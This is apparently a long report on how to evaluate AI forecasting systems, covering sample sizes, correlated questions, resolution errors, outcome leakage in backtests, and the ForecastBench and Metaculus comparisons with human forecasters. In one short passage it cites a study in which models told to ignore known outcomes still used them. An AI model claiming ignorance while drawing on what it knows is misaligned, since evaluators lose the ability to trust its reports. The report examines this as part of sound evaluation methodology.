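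Medical researchers have studied what it takes to check the whole range of probabilities at once. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 checks of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each check used 100 patients, and the model was assumed to be perfectly calibrated. Where the predicted risk was 90%, the observed frequencies on the calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. They calculated that estimating the calibration slope to within 0.15 would take 949 patients, and estimating it to within 0.10 would take 2,137. Checking a model whose predictions are closer together takes even more patients, because the smaller spread makes the slope harder to estimate.

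Comparing two forecasters also takes many settled questions. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated a perfect forecaster competing with others whose probabilities contained random errors. In a tournament of 50 independent questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. With 100 questions, a statistical test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

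All these calculations assume that the analyst fixed the sample size in advance. But public records keep growing, and a developer or critic may publish when the results suit their case. Someone who runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced points will reject a perfectly calibrated forecaster at least once about 19% of the time. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops tests that allow for repeated checking. Testing hundreds of leaderboard entries at once also raises the chance of a false rejection, and software such as *evalci* (2026) applies standard corrections for this.

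### Rare and costly events

It takes about 800 forecasts to tell a true frequency of 1% from one of 2%, because even that many would include only about 8 events in the first case and 16 in the second. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate that estimating a frequency of 1% to within 0.4 percentage points takes about 2,400 cases. For a frequency of 0.1%, the same relative precision takes about 24,000, because relative precision depends mainly on the number of events, which is about 24 in both samples.

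Having enough settled forecasts matters most when the event is expensive. An insurer that covers a $100 million loss and believes the risk is 1% expects to pay out $1 million per policy. If the real risk is 2%, it will pay out twice that on average. A run of 100 independent policies without a loss would not be very reassuring, since it has a 37% chance if the risk is 1% and a 13% chance if it is 2%.

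Weather services have far more data than most forecasters, but still too little to check forecasts of rare events well. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a system for forecasting heavy rain, was tested on the whole of 2024, which provided limited evidence for rain above 5 millimetres an hour and less for higher thresholds. For an event expected once in 50 years, 50 years of records give a standard error of about two percentage points, which is as large as the event's yearly probability. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the use of physics-style models in finance, argues that this difficulty reflects the limits of a purely statistical approach. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse without a long record of successes because they know the laws of motion. Without such a theory, it may be impossible to check a claim to distinguish a catastrophe with a 1% chance from one with a 2% chance.

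*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains why it doesn't work to judge forecasters only on the disasters that occurred, even if it saves work. The best strategy would then be to predict disaster every time, because false alarms wouldn't count.

### Linked questions

In 2024 Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of the mpox virus before the end of the year. The answers depended largely on how widely the strain spread, so a forecaster who misjudged the spread would be wrong about many countries at once. The 15 questions therefore provide more evidence of skill than one question would, but less than 15 independent ones.

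A common correction divides the number of questions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that with ten questions per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. If the 100 forecasts in the example were linked in this way, they would count as about 53, and z would shrink from −2.5 to −1.8. With a correlation of 0.2, they would count as about 36 and z would be −1.5, which is no longer enough to reject the system's claim.

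The analyst rarely knows the correlation, but can avoid having to guess it by resampling whole events:

1. Put all the questions about the same event in one group.
2. Draw groups at random, returning each one after drawing it, until there are as many groups as in the original record. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the calibration measure for this new record.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

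Linked questions enter or drop out together, so the width of the interval depends on the number of separate events as well as the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the equivalent correction with a formula. On a language-model test with several questions about each passage of text, the correction tripled the standard error, as would having one-ninth as many questions. In prediction markets, where many trades concern the same event, Le found that the corrected errors were about 50 times the uncorrected ones.

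These methods need enough groups to work well, and *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum. It warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate will actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. For small question sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

Metaculus proposed the simpler approach of giving linked questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three questions count as 1.5 and 64 count as about six. Metaculus acknowledges that the formula is a judgement call, but the choice can greatly affect rankings. When Metaculus reweighted the leaderboard of an AI forecasting tournament, one system fell from 18th to 36th place, even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

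### Errors in settling questions

So far, we have assumed that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose 5% are wrong, whether or not the event happened. Of 1,000 events with a true chance of 1%, about 10 will happen. On average, the record will miss 0.5 of these and wrongly include 49.5 of the other 990, for a total of 59. Perfect 1% forecasts will therefore appear to come true about 6% of the time.

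If outcomes are recorded wrongly at rate e and the true chance is p, the apparent frequency is p + e(1 − 2p). With 5% errors, 20% becomes 23%, 50% stays the same, 80% becomes 77% and 99% becomes 94%. A calibrated forecaster will therefore look overconfident, most noticeably at the extremes. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of errors grows in proportion. With 800 forecasts at 1%, the analyst would count about 47 events instead of 8 and confidently reject a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

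Errors in only one direction have a different effect. If the person settling the questions misses 5% of the events that happened but never invents one, 1% forecasts are hardly affected, while 99% forecasts appear to come true only 94% of the time.

Weather scientists have the same problem because their measurements contain errors. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, build on earlier work to construct scores that allow for these errors, given a statistical model of them. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies such scores when two records of past weather disagree, scoring the forecasts against each record in turn while assuming the other is the truth.

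### Generating questions automatically

People can write and settle only so many questions, so developers have begun to automate the work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Language models with web search drafted 14,073 questions from these texts, and other models checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could settle it. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 questions about events between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

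In January 2026, three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro settled the questions. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker on the 131 where they disagreed. A human expert then settled a random 100 by hand and found two wrong yes-or-no answers and two questions that the system should have annulled because the required data were unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%, and that 3.9% of the questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Outside forecasters, however, judged about 8% of a sample of 149 questions too flawed to settle.

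The larger sample makes some conclusions much firmer. About 29% of the events happened, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%. Even if links between the questions reduced the sample to a tenth of its size, chance would account for a gap of only about seven points. Random settlement errors don't explain the gap either, because they would push the observed share towards 50%, narrowing the gap. The sample was less conclusive about smaller differences. On 500 of the questions, splitting each into subquestions improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, but the improvement appeared in only 94.4% of resampled records. The researchers had also gathered the evidence for the subquestions two days later.

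The settled answers are not accurate enough to test extreme forecasts. Even if only 2% of the answers were reversed, as in the sample checked by hand, perfect 1% forecasts would appear to come true 3% of the time. The errors are also concentrated in certain kinds of questions, since the agents had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form and with obscure events that might have happened without being reported. Agreement among the agents is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

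Settling a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so checking 800 forecasts of 1% would take about 170 hours. But nearly all the harmful errors in such a group are events wrongly recorded as having happened. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, about 47 events will be recorded as having happened. An expert could check those in about ten hours, which would lower the recorded frequency from 6% to just under 1%.

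## Can a forecaster be tested on events that have already happened?

Collecting enough settled questions can take months, because someone has to record the forecasts and then wait for the events. A developer who changes a system every week can't wait that long to find out whether each change helped, so developers often run backtests. They choose a past date, limit the system to information from before that date, and ask it about later events whose outcomes are now known. They get a score within hours and can give every new model the same questions.

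A backtest is valid only if the system has no access to the outcomes. That is hard to ensure for an AI forecaster, which has learned from a large part of the web and usually searches it as well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcomes can leak through the choice of questions, the search engine and the model's memory.

### How outcomes leak into a backtest

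Suppose a backtest in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She died in 2022, which settled the question, but she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A forecaster could infer from the 2025 test date that the answer was no, because a yes could not have been settled by then. Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in earlier datasets. In one that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, at least 3.8% of the questions needed no forecasting. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Every question in the dataset had been settled by January 2024, and by then this one could only have been settled as yes. In another dataset, the share was at least 10%. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by the time of the test.

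Questions that developers generate from later news articles have a different flaw. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to an oddly specific question is probably yes. One dataset asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are like this. To measure how much the wording gave away, they trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind, without giving it any news. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method reached only 55% on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 59% on questions from another platform, Manifold.

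Search engines leak outcomes even when the user sets a date limit, because a page may keep its original date after an update or show current headlines in a sidebar. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organization that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

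Today's search engines can hint at later events through the way they rank old pages, even when the pages are correctly dated. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 prominently showed results about US politics, although the date had no strong association with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the covid-19 pandemic. Removing pages that mention later events does not remove these hints and can add a bias, because the original version of a removed page may have misled a forecaster at the time. A simple search that only matches words would avoid hints from ranking, but it would also find less useful material.

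The last way the outcome can leak into a test is through the model's memory. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end, to warn users that the model may lack later information. They don't guarantee that it has none, and the cutoff may not cover user feedback that they collected later for further training. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff of its GPT-4o model. When asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it knew of no such meeting. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This suggests that its training data included later information, but the model may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a November visit in October.

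A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, but using it leaves fewer questions to test on. Paleka and colleagues found that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates and that new models were appearing faster. This was shortening both the period available for a clean backtest and the longest horizon it could cover. Developers can't solve the problem by telling the model to ignore what it knows. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a study in which models pretended not to know the outcomes. Their Brier scores still differed by 52% from the scores obtained when models really didn't know.

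### The FiveThirtyNine dispute

These problems came to wide attention in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety, a US research organization, announced a "superhuman" forecaster called FiveThirtyNine. It used GPT-4o to search for articles, weigh the reasons for and against an event, and state a probability. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) backtested it on 177 Metaculus questions, relying on GPT-4o's stated cutoff and on date limits for the articles. Its accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. Phan and colleagues called the system superhuman because it matched the crowd, and crowds usually forecast better than individuals.

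Critics soon questioned the date limits. In the online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one commenter ran a search based on a test question, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, and limited the results to the period before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The commenter later found that FiveThirtyNine's code did check when a page was last updated, but doubted that web pages record this reliably.

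Halawi then ran FiveThirtyNine on 324 newer questions. Its Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, so it trailed the crowd by about as much as it beat someone who always says 50%. Halawi also pointed out that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question.

The original result was weak even if nothing had leaked. FutureSearch objected in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* that the system beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment, which Phan and colleagues had not applied to the crowd's forecasts. (FutureSearch disclosed that such a system, if it worked, would make much of its business obsolete.) According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the adjustment improved FiveThirtyNine's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, while the crowd's was 0.0952. On 177 questions,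 chance could easily explain either difference from the crowd.

Phan and colleagues defended the word "superhuman" by comparing FiveThirtyNine with image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman on a standard test even though specially altered images can fool them. They acknowledged that their system did poorly on very recent events and sometimes gave inconsistent probabilities. They had filtered out articles that obviously contained later information, which answers part of the objection about leakage but does not address the ranking of search results or GPT-4o's memory.

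Halawi's rerun is good evidence that FiveThirtyNine did not match the crowd in general, but it was informal. It does not prove that leakage caused the earlier result, because GPT-4o's ordinary knowledge was also more out of date for the newer questions. The dispute does not show what current systems can do, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its more recent claim on that benchmark, which collects forecasts before the outcomes are known.

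### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the analyst concludes that it remembers some of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model only questions settled at least 30 days after its cutoff, so it could not have seen any of the outcomes. They divided each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its Brier score with the crowd's in each half. Four of the five models did significantly better against the crowd in the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An analyst using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that all four had leakage.

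The explanation is that a model's legitimate information goes out of date. A month after its cutoff, a model without search is still roughly up to date on who holds office, what things cost and which negotiations are under way. A year later, much of that has changed. Zhang and Stadie tested this by comparing all five models over the same few months of 2026. The gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The differences between the models had come mainly from how long a period each model's questions covered.

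Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 in both periods. The model may have no leakage, or the earlier questions may have been harder and it would have scored 0.20 on them if remembered outcomes hadn't lowered its score by 0.05. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, the average reduction from leakage in this example could be anything from 0 to 0.85, the difference between the observed score and the worst possible one. Adding more questions doesn't narrow this range, because the analyst still sees only the score after any reduction.

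### Why a partial leak does so much damage

A model does not need to remember an outcome fully to benefit from it. Let h be the forecast it would make honestly and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast part of the way from h to y. If w is the fraction of the distance covered, the new forecast is

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

Its error is p − y = (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². The saving is

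(h − y)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = (h − y)² × w(2 − w).

The table shows the effect for an event that happened and that the model would honestly have given a 40% chance.

| Fraction of the distance covered (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Moving a forecast halfway to the actual outcome achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in Brier score, because the score squares the error. Remembering the outcome therefore lowers the score more when the forecast would otherwise have been further off. If the model would have given a 90% chance to an event that happened, perfect memory could lower its score by only 0.01.

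To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same text, including articles about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's articles gave the outcomes. The number of times each article appeared varied at random from 0 to 64. A single appearance improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 appearances improved it by 0.063. With 64 appearances, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the improvement on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the articles. The formula also doesn't account for leaked information that misleads the model.

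Even a low average rate of leakage can therefore have a large effect on the score. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the developers of another system, AIA Forecaster, found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If a forecaster reads ten results per question and leaks occur independently, about 15% of the questions will have at least one leak. The effect on the score depends on whether those questions had surprising outcomes.

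### Two ways to estimate leakage

Zhang and Stadie show that an analyst can estimate leakage with one reliable piece of outside information, such as the exact date of the training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge goes out of date gradually, but remembered outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a score that suddenly worsens there suggests leakage. This test assumes that the published cutoff date is right and that nothing else, such as the kind of question, changes abruptly at the same time.

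At the cutoff, the score of the trained copy that had read the outcomes worsened by 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. But reading the outcomes had improved the first copy's score by only 0.024 on average. The jump was too large because most of the planted outcomes were "no", which had made that copy lean towards "no" on every question. This did little harm before the cutoff, when few of the events happened, but it made the forecasts worse afterwards, when more of them did. Other effects can make the jump too small. Some events are practically decided before the cutoff but officially settled after it, and the training data may include little news from the last few weeks before the cutoff. So a clear jump is evidence of leakage, but its size can't reliably be used to correct the score, and the absence of a jump doesn't rule out leakage.

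The method does detect contamination in a case already documented by other evidence. The share of dated programming problems that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved dropped by about nine percentage points at each model's own cutoff, with no significant drop for either model at the other dates tested. On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie compared four newer models with two whose cutoffs were later, and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff.

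They also had a cleaner comparison for GPT-5.5, because two older OpenAI models had submitted forecasts to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known. Relative to those forecasts, GPT-5.5's score worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is the only sign of leakage they found in a current model's forecasts. It rests on 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the same comparison showed jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no jump was expected.

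The other option is to use a second model whose cutoff is earlier than the whole test period. Suppose the model under test scores 0.06 better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, and the second model scores 0.05 better on the same earlier questions than on the later ones. Memory can't explain the second model's advantage, so the analyst subtracts it and attributes the remaining 0.01 to leakage. A backtest score of 0.13 then becomes 0.14. This method requires the second model's performance to change over time in the same way as the tested model's would without leakage, though the two don't have to be equally accurate. The analyst can't fully check this, because nobody can observe how a model that may remember the outcomes would perform without that memory.

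Zhang and Stadie applied this method to five models whose raw scores looked suspicious, using GPT-5 as the clean model. After the adjustment, none showed significant leakage. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimate for their main target, a Qwen model, rose to 0.055, so a bad choice of comparison can create the appearance of leakage. The test could also have missed substantial leakage. The Qwen model's developer gives only a year for its cutoff, so the model may have seen outcomes from both periods, and equal leakage in both would cancel out. The smallest effects the test could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098 across the five models. These are several times the difference between the best AI forecasters, as the next test shows.

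### Frozen archives, disguised events and live tests

Developers can try to prevent leakage instead of estimating it. One way is to save a large collection of web pages when the questions are written and let the forecaster search only that collection. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,417 of the automatically generated questions from late 2025 described in the previous section, storing about 10,100 pages per question. The best AI agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131, and the next best, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 0.143.

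Because the archive doesn't change, researchers can repeat a test exactly and vary one thing at a time. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to use research summaries prepared by another system, its score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, which suggests much of its lead came from finding better information. Running the Claude agent on all the questions would cost under $800, an average of $0.55 per question.

An archive has to be built before the outcomes are known, and it may not contain the page that a forecaster needs. Liptay and colleagues ran the Claude agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them every run put the probability on the wrong side of 50%. They could not tell whether the archive lacked the crucial information, the agent had judged it badly, or the outcome was unlikely. An archive also doesn't stop a model from using what it remembers from training. Claude Opus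 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of what had happened after the questions were written. Each archive therefore becomes useless for testing new models with later cutoffs, and someone has to build another.

Another approach is to disguise the events so that the model can't recognize them. For *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) wrote timelines of five real events, including a US tariff dispute and the legal battle over TikTok. They replaced every name and shifted all the dates in a timeline by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models then tried to identify the original event. If any model named it, the researchers rejected the timeline. If a model recognized only the type of event, they changed more details and tried again. The forecasters read each timeline up to a certain date and predicted what came next.

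To check whether memory helped, Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates. The models gained an average of only one point out of 100 on what the researchers call a calibration score, though it measures accuracy. This suggests that memory helped little on these events, at least for yes-or-no questions. But five events are too few to support a general conclusion, even though they yielded more than 25,000 such questions. Disguising the events also removes legitimate knowledge. Someone forecasting a tariff dispute would normally consider how the president had behaved before, but a model that reads only about an invented leader can't do that. The test therefore measures how well a model reasons from a supplied timeline, not how well it would forecast with search and full background knowledge.

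A live test avoids all these forms of leakage, which is why Metaculus chose to compare bots and people on questions that were still open. A system can still copy market prices, though. The main drawback is the delay. By the time enough questions are settled, the developer may have replaced the model, and the result would then describe a system that few people still use. Other researchers also can't repeat the test, because the web has changed and the outcomes are known.

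Backtests with strict cutoffs are still useful during development. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists several systems whose developers relied on them and that later did well on open questions, but developers who ran none were also competitive, so it is unclear how much the backtests helped. A developer can reasonably use a backtest to choose between two designs, especially if both have the same model and search tools and would benefit from similar leaks. A public claim about accuracy also needs a live test, because the size of any leak then matters and can't be determined from a backtest score alone.

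## What does a claim to match the best human forecasters show?

The most prominent claim about AI forecasters in 2026 is that they now match superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander made this claim at the start of July in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), citing company founders who described large profits on prediction markets. Such stories are weak evidence, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell theirs. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute published a more careful version of the claim, with results from a live test.

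### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which consists of regular rounds of 500 new yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. For these, entrants on the main leaderboard also receive the platform's own forecast, usually a market price, as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. The overall score averages the scores on the two halves.

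The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and today's systems answer different ones, so raw Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains how the benchmark adjusts for this by subtracting a question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error. On a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event did not happen, the market's squared error is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has a squared error of 0.49 and an adjusted score of 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15, where lower is better. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each forecaster together.

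The leaderboard then converts the result to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100, and always stating 50% scores 50. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70, and 0.04 becomes 80. For a single forecast, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that the index is therefore not guaranteed to be proper. Because the index is calculated from the average Brier score, it ranks forecasters in the same order as that score does.

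### The July 2026 result

The best AI system on the main leaderboard came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. The institute compared its accuracy with that of the superforecasters' median forecast and found a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would put the system at least this far behind about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these p-values is low enough to reject equal accuracy, so the institute concluded that these systems had "likely reached parity".

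On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment because dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and that the statistical comparison with them becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published any results by early December. The July result was still the latest ForecastBench evidence when Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*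 in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, replied within days. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but most of its objections concern facts that others can check.

One objection is that the 2024 test did not show superforecasters at their best. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they had many questions and little time. About eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in the company's ordinary work. These are good reasons to think a full team would be harder to match.

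The effect of the human forecasts' age is harder to assess. Developers now know what the dataset questions look like and can design their systems for them, an advantage the superforecasters did not have in 2024. But if market prices have become more accurate since then, today's systems need more skill to beat them by the same margin. Only a new round of human forecasts can show which effect is larger.

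AI developers also get many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected that, with enough evaluations, one system would eventually pass the human score "by chance". In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, after more questions were settled, only one did. The 17 entries in July are harder to explain by luck, although related systems tend to be lucky on the same questions.

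Good Judgment's counterexample is weaker. It cites a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 decision, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and stating 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on one correct forecast by just 0.006.

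### Copying the market price

Entrants can do fairly well on market questions by repeating the price they receive. The institute found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses the benchmark's published data to calculate what a forecaster would score by submitting the supplied price unchanged. On 11 August 2026, that score would have been a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both improved on the price. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than 70.9. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying it.

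A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. One highly ranked anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of questions. But half of all the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would often end up near the market. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

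Dominus also tested 527 entries separately against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. Without the correction, 2.5% of entries with no real advantage would wrongly appear better than the market in a two-sided 5% test. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, so about two would appear to beat it even if none had a real advantage. Before the correction, two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which allows about 5% of reported discoveries to be false. Under it, a p-value of 0.004 would count as significant only if at least 43 entries had done that well.

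Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the entrants saw, but the scores compare entries with the price on the due date, ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 versus 0.084. Some of the 442 may therefore have been as accurate as the price they received, and an entry could improve on that price and still fail the test.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for Cassi and the superforecasters are still meaningful, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for scoring well on some of the same questions.

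Even if both the superforecasters and Cassi beat the market, the data can't show which is better. The superforecasters' average adjusted score was −0.0173, with a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016, and Cassi's was −0.0220. The difference of 0.0047 is small compared with the uncertainty. On the August scale, the superforecasters' interval corresponds to an index of about 73 to 80. The interval is wide because only 57 of their market questions had been settled, compared with 521 dataset questions. The two types of question count equally in the overall score, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question.

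### Why the human score fell

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points, although they had made no new forecasts. An adjusted score can be negative, so the benchmark adds the market's average error on all settled questions before taking the square root. That average rose as harder questions were settled, which lowered the index.

| Date | Market's average error | Superforecasters' adjusted score | Sum | Brier Index |
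|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | 0.056 | −0.017 | 0.039 | 80.3 |
| 10 August | 0.077 | −0.017 | 0.060 | 75.6 |

Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable. In August, Cassi was one point ahead of the superforecasters, but comparing its August figure of 76.6 with their April figure would show them ahead by almost four points. Adjusted scores avoid this problem.

The adjustment could still favour one side if the market is easier to beat on some kinds of question. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%. But reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the whole pool changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

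### Professionals and bots on the same questions

When people and AI systems answer the same questions, their scores can be compared without adjusting for difficulty. Metaculus' *FutureEval* makes this comparison by asking professional forecasters some of the questions from its tournaments for AI forecasters, which it calls bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season. Ten professionals, chosen for their records on Metaculus, had three days to answer each of 99 questions. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly answers Good Judgment's objection about teamwork. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

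Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and ten bots into another. It chose the bots by their scores on other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not help a bot get onto the team. For an event that happened, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability).

Zero means a tie, and a negative average means the professionals did better. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. At −1.25, they gave it about 99% as much.

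| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is large and clear. The further change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

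The team result does not apply to a single bot. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer ranking of individuals, professionals took the first four places and six of the first ten. Adding many more bots to a team didn't help, as a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

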